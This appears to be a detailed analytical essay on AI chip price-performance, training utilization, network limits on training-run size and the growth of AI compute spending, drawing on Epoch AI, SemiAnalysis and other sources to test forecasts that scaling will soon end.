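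The speeds in the table exclude sparsity, a technique that sets half the numbers in a calculation to zero and skips them. Nvidia's headline figures have usually included it, which doubles them, although Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) remark in *NVIDIA GTC 2025* that no one uses it. For Rubin, Nvidia replaced this technique with hardware that detects zeros automatically. It advertises 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for the chip, which reaches that speed only on data with many zeros. The table also omits the A100's 8-bit and 4-bit modes because they handle only whole numbers and developers did not train large models with them.

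Nvidia first advertised Rubin with 13 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The specification is now 22, about eleven times the bandwidth of the A100, though Chu and colleagues expect early shipments to reach only about 20. Ma and Patterson's figure of sevenfold growth apparently used the earlier specification.

### Work per dollar and per watt

The V100 provides 12.5 billion 16-bit operations per second per dollar, and the GB200 provides 68 billion, or 5.4 times as many. The next table shows values relative to the V100, which is set to 1, and uses 1,800 watts for Rubin's power.

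| Chip | Per dollar, 16 bits | Per dollar, lowest precision | Per watt, 16 bits | Per watt, lowest precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A100 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| H100 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| GB200 | 5.4 | 22 | 5.0 | 20 |
| GB300 | 4.7 | 28 | 4.3 | 26 |
| Rubin | 5.2 | 45 | 5.3 | 47 |

Over the nine years from the V100 to Rubin, performance per dollar grew about 20% a year at 16 bits, doubling every 3.8 years, and 53% a year at the lowest precision, doubling every 1.6 years. Correcting for inflation would make both nine-year gains roughly 30% larger. The V100's price is uncertain, but Rubin is better value at 16 bits unless the V100 cost less than $2,000.

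The 16-bit column partly supports Dettmers. Neither the GB300 nor Rubin improves on the GB200's performance per dollar, and the differences between the three are smaller than the uncertainty in their prices. This is partly because Nvidia doubled the width of Rubin's matrix circuits only for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Chu and colleagues attribute that choice to Nvidia's belief that most AI work will move to those formats. At 8 bits, Rubin does about twice as much computation per dollar as the GB200 and more than four times as much as the H100.

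The column most relevant to buyers changes over time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* treats 8-bit formats as already common, both for running models and for training at the major laboratories. But according to Epoch AI, new formats took three to four years to spread widely in the past, so the lowest-precision column overstates what most buyers can get from a chip when it comes out.

One way to account for differences in precision is to multiply the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so that halving the precision and doubling the speed leaves the result unchanged. By this measure, Rubin offers about 11 times as much per dollar as the V100, or 31% more each year. The remaining factor of four in the 45-fold gain comes from the move from 16 bits to 4, which developers probably cannot repeat.

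Other measures show slower growth. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a widely used chart, counts 32-bit operations. The H100 does about 4.3 times as many of these as the V100 for three times the price, so 32-bit performance per dollar rose only about 40% in five years. AI developers had already moved most of their arithmetic to shorter numbers by around 2018, when data center chips could reasonably seem to have peaked if judged by 32-bit speed. Memory bandwidth matters more to these developers now, and bandwidth per dollar has grown only about fourfold since the V100, or 16% a year.

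### Epoch AI's fitted trends

Epoch AI adds up the computing power of all the chips sold in a quarter and divides it by what buyers paid, so chips that sold more count for more, unlike in a list of flagship chips. Its series covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon from early 2023 to the end of 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. It measures computing power as operations times bits, so lower precision alone doesn't raise the figure.

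Performance per dollar grew at a fitted rate of 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, when most buyers were still choosing the H100, and then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. The series covers just 12 quarters and one large change of generation, so it is weak evidence about the long run, and it would have looked like good evidence for Dettmers's argument if it had ended in mid-2024.

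Google's and Amazon's chips are counted at the prices the companies pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its profit. This makes Google's and Amazon's chips look cheaper, but it doesn't explain the growth, since Epoch AI's figures show the average for Nvidia's main chips alone rising about 2.8-fold over the period, compared with 2.5-fold for all chips. The GB300 is a bigger problem for the growth figure because it beats the GB200 only at 4 bits. Counting every Nvidia chip at 8 bits instead lowers the growth to roughly 32% a year.

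Longer series also show performance per dollar growing by about 30% a year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, reports that it has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown 32% a year. It also reports that the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100 of 2016. This comparison is less useful for testing the 2018 claim because it starts before the V100, which was about six times as fast as the P100 at 16 bits. It also seems to count the H100 at 8 bits and the P100 at 16. With both at 16 bits, the gain is eight- or ninefold.

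Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that the 16-bit speed of single chips, regardless of price, grew 36% a year. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that the energy efficiency of leading chips improved by about 40% a year. The efficiency of the flagship chips in the table improved more slowly than that at 16 bits, by about 20% a year from the V100 to Rubin, and faster at their lowest precision.

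### What an hour of Rubin costs

The purchase price leaves out electricity, cooling and the building. A forum author's estimate for Rubin includes them in a simple way:

1. A Rubin GPU does 3.5 times as many 4-bit operations per second as a GB200.
2. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs needs about 225 kilowatts, and a GB200 rack with the same number needs about 140. Each GPU therefore takes up 1.6 times as much of a data center's power.
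3. A year's use of a one-gigawatt data center may cost 20% more with the newer equipment.
4. Multiplying 1.6 by 1.2 gives about 1.9, so an hour on a Rubin GPU costs about 90% more.
5. Dividing 3.5 by 1.9 gives 1.8, so 4-bit arithmetic is about 1.8 times cheaper.

The 20% in the third step is a guess, but a more detailed calculation gives the same answer. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, added up the costs of owning and running each system and got $3.57 per GPU-hour for Rubin and $1.84 for the GB200, a ratio of 1.94. Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic is only about 1.5 times cheaper than that of the GB300, which costs $2.36 per GPU-hour.

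Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 at 16 bits, but each operation costs about 20% more. Memory bandwidth per dollar improves by about 40%, while memory capacity per dollar falls by almost a quarter. Developers therefore have little reason to buy Rubin for its arithmetic if they train at 16 bits, but several reasons to buy it if they run large models at 4 bits. Since the two chips came out about two years apart, a 1.8-fold gain is 34% a year, close to the long-run trend.

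### Measured costs

Peak speeds are a poor guide to the cost of running a model, and estimates based on them can be too high or too low. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, runs a public benchmark called InferenceX, in which GPUs serve language models to many users at once. Its *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* gives the cost of a million tokens from DeepSeek R1, a large open model, run at 8-bit precision. The cost depends on how fast each user receives text, because the same chip can serve fewer users at once when it answers each of them faster.

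| Tokens per second per user | H100 | GB200 | GB200 is cheaper by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | $0.59 | $0.082 | 7 |
| 77 | $1.45 | $0.091 | 16 |
| 100 | $2.18 | $0.11 | 20 |

On paper, the GB200 does 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations as the H100 at 1.6 times the hourly cost, which should cut the cost per operation by a factor of only 1.6. The measured gain is far larger, mainly because the GB200 has more and faster memory and sits in a rack that links 72 GPUs closely. The test favors the GB200 because a big model and fast replies heavily strain the H100's memory and links.

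Training did not improve as sharply at first. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (August 2025) calculated that a GB200 had to train a model 1.6 times as fast as an H100 for the training to cost the same. Its peak speed is high enough for that, but nobody was yet using it for the largest training runs because the racks were unreliable and the software was immature.

Nvidia's advertising for Rubin went well beyond the early results. DataCenterNews reported that Nvidia promised up to ten times the throughput per megawatt and a tenth of the cost per token for one common type of large model. The cloud company CoreWeave then announced a tenfold gain in tokens per megawatt. Ibarra and colleagues point out that CoreWeave compared Rubin with GB200 results from 2025, before a year of software improvements, and chose the reply speed at which the gap was widest. Tokens from the GB200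 as it ran in July 2026 cost about 1.5 times as much as Rubin's at ordinary speeds and 3 times as much at high speeds. CoreWeave had tested a pre-production rack, and Ibarra and colleagues had not verified the numbers. Rubin's software was still at an early stage, so its lead may grow.

According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, memory bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each GPU generation, but the delay before data starts to arrive stays the same. Bandwidth alone would allow a server with eight B200 GPUs, the standalone version of the GB200, to generate about 3,000 tokens per second for a single user of the model GLM-5. The fastest result with ordinary software was 181 tokens per second, on the newer GB300. A program that removes most of the waiting between steps reached 340 on the B200 server.

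### Were the gains one-off features?

The GB200 does over five times as much 16-bit work per dollar as the V100. Dettmers could accept all these numbers and attribute the gains to one-off features, but three of the features on his list cannot explain this gain because Nvidia was already selling them by 2017. The P100 had 16-bit precision and high-bandwidth memory, and the V100 had matrix circuits.

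Much of that gain came from getting more transistors per dollar. The V100 has 21 billion transistors and Rubin has 336 billion. At the prices in the first table, which include memory and Nvidia's profit, a billion transistors cost about $470 in the V100 and $185 in Rubin. At least for GPU buyers, this drop is hard to reconcile with the industry estimate that transistors stopped getting cheaper in 2011.

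The GB300 fits Dettmers's description much better. Patel and colleagues explain that Nvidia increased the chip's 4-bit speed by 50% by removing many of the circuits for 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need but AI does not. Nvidia can hardly get the same gain this way again.

Rubin's 3.5-fold gain over the GB200 comes from having 1.4 times as many processing units, a clock that runs 1.25 times as fast, and matrix circuits that are twice as wide for short numbers. A finer manufacturing process helped make room for the extra units, as did moving the input and output circuits onto chiplets, small separate pieces of silicon in the same package. None of these changes needed numbers shorter than 4 bits. Rubin can store a model's parameters at about 3 bits each, using each 3-bit code to look up one of eight values, but it then does the arithmetic at 8 bits. For Kimi K3, a model with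 2.8 trillion parameters, Ibarra and colleagues calculate that this cuts storage from about 1,490 gigabytes to 1,090, so that four GPUs can hold the parameters instead of six.

Dettmers is right that each of these steps has a limit, but engineers have kept finding new steps, and nothing in the past eight years suggests a peak in 2018. His argument is stronger as a forecast, because much of the improvement came from lower precision, which can't go much lower. The remaining options are newer generations of memory, larger packages, more chiplets and stacked chips.

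Nvidia's roadmap uses all of them. Patel and colleagues described Rubin Ultra, planned for 2027, as a package with four large compute chips instead of two and sixteen stacks of memory instead of eight. It would have a terabyte of memory and twice Rubin's speed. Because it would also use twice the silicon, arithmetic wouldn't get much cheaper, and the main benefit would be more memory available to each processor. The published speed is probably too high, since the same roadmap listed Rubin at 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second without sparsity, and the chip came out at 35,000.

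Feynman is due after that, in 2028. Ibarra and colleagues call it a completely new architecture, with vertically stacked chips and instructions that avoid moving useless data. Stacking shortens the distance data has to travel, and data movement is the constraint Dettmers stresses most. Nvidia has not given a price or speed, so the gain can't yet be judged.

Prices could also fall without new engineering. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. At the price Google pays for its own TPU v6e, the chip delivers about 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as the GB300. Stronger competition might therefore make computing several times cheaper, but only once, because companies can't sell below cost for long.

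### Memory prices in 2026

Rising memory prices have increased the cost of making GPUs. The B200 contains 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI estimates costs about $15 per gigabyte, so memory accounts for about $2,900 of the chip's $6,400 production cost. Suppliers raised the price of high-bandwidth memory by nearly 20% for 2026, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. That adds about $580 to the cost of making a B200, less than 2% of its selling price. If Nvidia kept its usual margin of about 75%, the buyer would pay about $2,300 more.

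Ordinary memory also became much more expensive, and Rubin racks need a lot of it. A fully equipped rack has about 55 terabytes attached to its central processors. This memory costs about $5,200 per GPU at the $6.77 per gigabyte that Chu and colleagues assume Nvidia pays, and over $8,000 at the market price of $10.63. Nvidia's long-term contracts thus protect its customers from part of the increase. AMD's customers are more exposed because its competing racks contain about twice as much of this memory, and the companies that assemble them buy some of it. These increases are large enough to delay improvements in price-performance by some months, but too small to cancel out a doubling of speed.

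GPUs have also improved far more slowly than developers' use of computing power has grown. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. In Dettmers's account, better GPUs used to cancel the exponential cost of scaling. Since 2020 they have offset only a small part of it, so most of the growth in compute has come from developers spending more.

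## Linking many GPUs: utilization and network limits

Developers have increased training compute mostly by buying more GPUs, which works only if thousands of GPUs can train one model without spending most of their time waiting for each other. Fu argues that developers get much less work out of their GPUs than they could. Dettmers expects improvements in how chips are connected to run out in 2026 or 2027. Published training figures confirm that utilization is about as low as Fu says, but engineers could realistically recover only enough to match about one year of growth in training compute. The network will eventually limit the size of training runs too, but probably not by 2027.

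### Four ways to divide the work

In each training step, a model processes a batch of several million tokens and then adjusts its parameters. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe four ways to divide this work among GPUs:

- In data parallelism, each group of GPUs has its own copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups then add up the adjustments they have calculated, so the traffic depends on the number of parameters.
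- In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a piece of every layer. The GPUs have to combine their partial results several times per layer, for every token.
- In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds a few whole layers and passes its results to the next GPU, as on an assembly line.
- Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks ("experts") and sends each token to only a few of them. The experts sit on different GPUs, and the tokens travel to them.

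The table shows how many numbers the GPUs exchange in one step. In this made-up example, the model has N = 80 billion parameters and L = 100 layers. The batch has b = 4 million tokens, d = 10,000 values represent each token, and the work is split k = 8 ways.

| Method | Numbers exchanged | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 2N(k − 1) | 1.1 trillion |
| Tensor | 4bLd(k − 1) | 112 trillion |
| Pipeline | 2bd(k − 1) | 0.56 trillion |
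| Expert | 2bd(L − 1)(k − 1)/k | 6.9 trillion |

Tensor parallelism sends so much data that engineers usually keep it inside one server or rack, where the links are fastest. Pipeline parallelism sends the least, but GPUs at later stages sit idle until the first results reach them. With p stages and a batch cut into m pieces, the idle share of the time is (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m). For 16 stages, that is 48% with 16 pieces and 19% with 64. Newer schedules remove nearly all of this idle time by postponing calculations that no other GPU needs yet. Large runs combine several methods because any single one, used alone, would create too much traffic.

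The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training a model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Data moved at 160 gigabytes per second between the eight GPUs in a server, but at only 50 between servers. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, split the layers into 16 stages and spread the experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Sending tokens to the experts took about as long as the arithmetic, so doing one after the other would have roughly halved the speed. DeepSeek made the GPUs do both at once, sent each token to at most four servers and set aside 20 processing units on every GPU to handle the traffic. Almost all of the communication then took place during the arithmetic.

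### What 20% utilization means

*CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, uses the standard definition of utilization:

MFU = (operations the model needs per token × tokens per second) / (number of GPUs × peak operations per second)

DeepSeek did not publish a utilization figure, but its other numbers are enough to calculate one:

1. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times their product is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
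2. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 9.6 billion GPU-seconds.
3. Each GPU therefore did about 340 trillion operations per second.
4. That is 17% of the chip's peak speed at 8 bits and 35% of its peak at 16 bits.

DeepSeek did most of the matrix arithmetic at 8 bits, so 17% is the fairer figure, and it is close to the 20% in Together AI's summary of Fu's case. But DeepSeek kept attention and several other parts at higher precision, so the run could not have reached the 8-bit peak. The six-times rule also leaves out the arithmetic inside attention, which adds 29% for texts of 8,192 tokens in the 8-billion-parameter model that *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* describes. A similar addition would raise DeepSeek-V3's figure to about 22%. The precision has to be stated with any utilization figure because, as the same paper shows, a model that trains at 4 bits can exceed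 100% of the 16-bit peak.

Utilization has fallen when measured against the 16-bit peak. Meta's LLaMA 65B reached 49% on 2,048 A100s, according to *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that the AI company Reflection pretrained on 6,144 GB300s in 21.9 days. Utilization was 21% in steady operation and 18% on average, and it was lower with long texts. Each GB300 averaged only about 290 trillion operations per second by the six-times rule, fewer than each of DeepSeek's H800s, although the GB300's 16-bit peak is 2.5 times the H800's.

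Three runs are too few to separate the causes, but two are likely. Peak speeds have grown faster than memory and network speeds, and a mixture-of-experts model does little arithmetic for the amount of data it moves. Beam uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token, while LLaMA used all of its parameters. Fu can point to more unused capacity because of the decline. The decline also supports Dettmers's warning that extra arithmetic is useless if a chip can't get data fast enough, and it means that gains in peak speed per dollar overstate how much cheaper training has become.

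Fu is also right about inference. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that each H800 in DeepSeek's own service generates 1,850 tokens per second. At two operations per active parameter per token, that is 7% of the GPU's 8-bit peak. Utilization reaches 15% when a GPU processes users' prompts, which it can do many tokens at a time. Low utilization also raises the cost of reinforcement learning (RL). In Beam's RL run, 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs generated text for every GPU that updated the model.

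### How much software can recover

Some GPUs can't reach their advertised speed even on a single large matrix multiplication, the easiest work for them. *LLMQ* (2025) timed this operation on several cheaper Nvidia chips. The L40S reached 270 trillion of its advertised 362 trillion operations per second, and the DGX Spark reached about 70% of its peak, though two consumer cards slightly exceeded theirs. A full training run also has to move data between chips and do work other than matrix multiplication.

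LLaMA's 49% utilization suggests that 40% to 50% is an ambitious but reasonable target, 2 to 2.5 times Fu's 20%. Training at 4 bits instead of 8 could add to that gain. Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that it makes pretraining of Llama 3.1 405B 1.9 times as fast. Together, the two gains would multiply useful compute by about 4 to 5. Training compute for frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year, so achieving both would replace roughly one year of buying GPUs.

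For inference, there is a detailed record of what software alone can do. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, repeatedly measured how fast various chips served a new model with 1.6 trillion parameters in the six weeks after its release:

| Chip | Gain | Time | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | about 1.7-fold | 6 weeks | Better kernels, wider spread of experts |
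| Nvidia B300 | 3-fold | under a week | One 4-bit kernel for many experts, experts split over 4 GPUs instead of 8 |
| AMD MI355X | over 100-fold | 26 days | Proper kernels in place of slow general-purpose code |

AMD's gain mostly reflects a bad start. On the first day, its chip gave each user one or two tokens per second, slower than people read. Nvidia's B200 is a better guide to how much room for improvement remains, because its software worked well from the beginning. Its output at 50 tokens per second per user rose from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt. Even Nvidia had trouble with its own serving program, which assumed the layer width of earlier DeepSeek models. Its engineers removed the check that reported the mismatch, and for more than a week the program ran on default settings and produced corrupted text.

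In another software method, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model then reads its parameters once for several tokens. Reflection measured speedups of 2.0 to 3.0 times for a single user of Beam and 1.9 to 2.8 times for 32 users.

The DeepSeek V4 work took thousands of engineering hours. If AI can write more of the kernels, as Fu says it already does under human guidance, new chips will reach their peak performance sooner. That would help because a chip generation lasts only about two years, but it would not raise the peak.

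### Why linked racks can run larger models

Shan and colleagues also report that, on the first day, the GB200 rack, which links 72 GPUs, performed up to five times as well as the B200, which has nearly the same chip but sits in servers that link only eight. Part of the difference came from dividing the work better, with some GPUs processing prompts and others generating output, but much of it came from keeping the traffic between experts on the fast links.

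A calculation of the largest model that each system can serve shows why this matters. An eight-GPU H100 server has 640 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and a GB200 rack has about 14 terabytes. Reading one full memory stack takes 20 milliseconds on the H100 and 24 on the GB200, so the newer memory is no quicker to read through. Suppose each user should get 80 tokens per second:

1. With a small model guessing ahead, assume that text comes out three times as fast, about the best speedup measured for Beam. A pass through the large model may then take 37.5 milliseconds instead of 12.5.
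2. Let half of the memory hold parameters at 4 bits each and the other half hold the users' key-value caches.
3. If the model is spread over a chain of n servers or racks, a pass takes (n + 1) × t/2, where t is the time to read a full stack. Every system in the chain has to read its parameters, which takes t/2 each time, and reading the caches adds another t/2 in total.
4. For both the H100 and the GB200, n can be at most 2. The pass takes 30 milliseconds on the H100 and 36 on the GB200.
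5. Two H100 servers have 640 gigabytes for parameters, enough for about 1.3 trillion. Two GB200 racks have 14 terabytes, enough for about 27 trillion.

All the GPUs in a linked system read their memory at the same time, so adding GPUs makes room for more parameters without increasing the read time. Linking 72 GPUs instead of 8 accounts for a factor of 9 in the roughly 21-fold increase, and the larger memory of each GPU accounts for a factor of 2.4. Real limits are lower because the calculation leaves out network delays and arithmetic time.

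The calculation also assumes that all the experts in a layer must sit within one linked system. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* treats memory per linked system as a major constraint, but a reader objected that DeepSeek-V3 generates text on 320 GPUs in 40 separate servers. This example shows that experts can communicate over slower links with enough engineering work. But DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, well below the 1.3 trillion in the calculation, so it is not evidence that H100 servers could run a model 20 times that size at the same speed.

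### When the network limits training

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a three-month training run could get before GPUs spend too much time moving data. A larger run with the same deadline needs more GPUs, so each GPU gets a smaller piece of each layer. Cutting the side of a square piece in half leaves a quarter of the arithmetic but half of the traffic. Below a certain size, communication takes longer than computation. That size is

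d′ = 4C / (3B)

where d′ is the side of the piece, C is the number of multiply-and-add operations per second and B is the number of values per second that the network delivers. For a server with eight H100s, d′ is about 26,400.

Larger models have larger layers to divide, which makes room for more GPUs, but the compute they need grows even faster. If a model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, as an influential scaling law recommends, the largest efficient run is

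T = (1/960) × (b/L × C·t / (d′² × b′))²

Here t is the training time, b′ is the smallest number of tokens a server can efficiently process at once, and T is the number of multiply-and-add operations, each of which is two FLOP. The formula is for models without experts. Because of the square, doubling the batch size, doubling the training time or halving the number of layers quadruples the limit. The square also makes the result uncertain by a factor of 10 or even 100.

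In a fuller simulation, the limit for H100 servers was about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the point where utilization falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. The limit for the older A100 was higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because Nvidia roughly tripled the arithmetic speed of a server from one generation to the next but only doubled its network speed. This is an example of the problem Dettmers describes.

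Beyond that point, developers can still train faster by adding GPUs, though less efficiently. Latency, the minimum delay of each operation, eventually prevents even this:

1. A matrix multiplication and the exchange of its results take at least about 9 microseconds, however small the pieces are.
2. A model with 100 layers needs 400 of these in sequence per step, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
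3. Three months have room for about 2.2 billion such steps. At 4 million tokens each, the model can see about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 440 trillion parameters and a run of about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. More GPUs would not help.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated several ways to raise the limit on efficient training:

| Change | Limit for models without experts (FLOP) |
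|---|---|
| None (H100 servers) | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Links between all GPUs as fast as those within a server | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Batch size grows much faster with compute | 3 × 10³³ |

Larger batches would help most because they provide more work to do in parallel. But each additional token makes the parameter update only slightly more accurate, and beyond a "critical" batch size there is very little gain. How this size grows in larger runs is not well understood. The main estimate assumes that it rises with the sixth root of compute. DeepSeek's researchers found something closer to the cube root, which is used in the last row, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this optimistic. Making models wider and shallower would also help, though there is little research on how much this would reduce performance.

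The largest models of 2026 are still well below these limits. One estimate puts their pretraining at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, assuming three months on 200,000 H100s at 40% of the 8-bit peak. At DeepSeek-V3's 17% utilization, the total would be less than half that. If training compute grows fivefold a year, runs would reach the limit for H100 servers in late 2027 or early 2028, about when Dettmers expects scaling to end.

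But by then developers will mostly train on racks that link 72 GPUs, which moves the limit toward the third row of the table. Runs of that size would come around 2029, and the latency wall would be two or three years further off. Developers are likely to run short of money first, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices. The simulation is also optimistic in assuming that GPUs never fail.

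### Training across several sites

A developer may not find enough power for all its GPUs in one place and may need to spread a training run over several sites. The formulas for network traffic suggest that this is possible if the sites split the work by data parallelism. For example, a model with a trillion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens in three months, with 4 million tokens per step, takes about 1.6 seconds per step. If two sites each process half of the batch, each has to receive a trillion numbers per step, or 2 terabytes at 16 bits. The connection must therefore carry about 10 trillion bits per second in each direction, which is expensive but possible with a few optical fibers.

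Distance alone adds little delay to data parallelism between sites. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through fiber, and data parallelism adds that delay only about twice per step. Tensor parallelism would add it 400 times per step in a 100-layer model, for a total of at least 2 seconds. A second site therefore adds computing power but can't make up for slow links inside the first one.

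Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because the GPUs that generate text need only an updated copy of the model from time to time. For Beam, text generation and training ran at the same time without waiting for each other. The model practiced its tasks in isolated test environments, which Reflection also distributed across several regions and cloud providers.

### Will better racks stop helping by 2027?

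Dettmers considers racks the one part of the hardware that can still improve, though not for long. The serving calculation above gives one way to compare Nvidia's current and planned systems:

| System | GPUs linked | Memory (TB) | Time to read a stack (ms) | Largest model (trillion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 0.64 | 20 | 1.3 |
| GB200 rack | 72 | 14 | 24 | 27 |
| GB300 rack | 72 | 20 | 36 | 20 |
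| Rubin rack | 72 | 20 | 13 | 83 |
| Rubin Ultra rack (planned) | 144 | 110 | 13 | 442 |

The number of linked GPUs has not grown since the GB200. SemiAnalysis' *Jensen Math Changes Every Year* explains that Nvidia originally named the Rubin rack NVL144 because it had started to count the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. The rack still has the same design and 72 packages. The GB300 rack can serve only a smaller model at this speed, because its memory grew without getting faster. Rubin's improvement comes from faster memory, so Dettmers's forecast looks about right for links in 2026.

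The planned Rubin Ultra rack, called Kyber, would double the number of linked GPUs and hold more than five times as much memory. It was due in 2027, but according to second-hand reports it has been delayed again and will not be ready when the Rubin Ultra chips are. A delay would make 2027 another flat year, but it would not show that the gains are exhausted. Other companies already build larger linked systems. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 connects 384 chips, and Nesov puts the memory of Google's linked Ironwood chips at 50 terabytes or more. Copper cables carry data at these speeds for only a few meters, so linking many racks this closely will require optical connections. These can increase bandwidth but do little to shorten delays, so they would not remove the latency wall.

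A better argument for Dettmers's view is that larger racks may soon matter less. The estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest training runs of 2026 implies models with around 10 trillion parameters. Models of that size already fit in a single GB200 rack at 4 bits per parameter. Developers will need bigger racks only if they can afford to train much bigger models.

Better racks also take time to affect the models people use. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, notes that Microsoft had its first GB200 rack running in October 2024. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, trained partly on GB200s, in December 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model trained entirely on them, in February 2026. This delay of 14 to 16 months supports Fu's point that models lag behind the hardware. If Rubin takes as long, the first models trained on it will arrive around the end of 2027 or early in 2028. So even if racks stopped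 improving by Dettmers's deadline, their effect on models would continue after it.

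## How much computing power is being built, and at what cost

In December 2025 Dettmers predicted that scaling would last one more year, maybe two, because he thought its costs had gone from growing linearly to growing exponentially. They were already growing exponentially, because better chips had offset so little of the growth in compute. Nobody can pay exponentially rising costs forever, so he is right that scaling at this pace will end. But the figures for 2026 suggest that scaling will slow rather than stop, and that this will happen between about 2028 and 2030, later than he expected.

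### How fast compute is growing

The broadest measure is the computing power of all the AI chips sold in a quarter. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that this has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when buyers rushed to get the H100, it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a gap between chip generations, since Nvidia had not booked any Rubin sales by July. Epoch AI's older figure of 3.3-fold a year covers total capacity since 2022, including the 2023 surge.

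Other parts of the AI industry grow at different speeds. The last two rows of the table cover Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, the "hyperscalers" that own most AI data centers. The growth rates in those rows are Epoch AI estimates that The Next Web (2026) reported.

| What is growing | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs, since 2020 | 5-fold |
| Compute available to OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | about 4-fold |
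| Compute in the largest data center, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold |
| Compute sold worldwide per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Hyperscalers' capital spending | 1.7-fold |
| Hyperscalers' cash flow from operations | 1.23-fold |

Each quantity in the table has grown faster than the one below it, which is possible only while there is room to use more of what is available. Developers can devote a larger share of their chips to one training run and rent a larger share of the world's chips. Newer chips provide more compute per dollar, and the hyperscalers can spend a larger share of their cash. These shares all have limits, so the growth rates at the top of the table must eventually fall toward those at the bottom unless the lower rates rise.

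Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than compute. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, it grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The difference is largely because newer chips are better suited to running agents. The added agent capacity helps reinforcement learning more than pretraining.

The largest training run of known size is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. Much larger runs are now possible. The computing equipment at the biggest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, draws about 946 megawatts, by an Epoch AI estimate from September 2026. Epoch AI had projected that the site would reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July. If all of them trained one model for three months at 40% of their 8-bit peak, the run would use about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 14 times as much as Grok 4. At DeepSeek-V3's 17% utilization,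 it would use six times as much as Grok 4.

Epoch AI projects that no site will be much bigger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. A site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, should reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million in January 2028, which would return the size of the largest site to its earlier trend. Delays are more likely than early openings. A year in which the largest site barely grows would look like the end of scaling that Dettmers predicted, even with larger sites already under construction.

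### What has to happen to spending

If the amount of compute sold grows 2.5-fold a year and a dollar keeps buying the same amount of compute, spending must also grow 2.5-fold a year. If a dollar instead buys 30% more compute each year, which is about the long-run trend, the same growth in compute requires spending to grow 1.92-fold a year (2.5 / 1.3).

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that spending on AI chips and data centers will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The table below starts from $1 trillion and holds world output at $115 trillion.

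| Year | Spending if price-performance is flat | Spending if it improves 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.0 trillion (0.9% of world output) | $1.0 trillion (0.9%) |
| 2027 | $2.5 trillion (2.2%) | $1.9 trillion (1.7%) |
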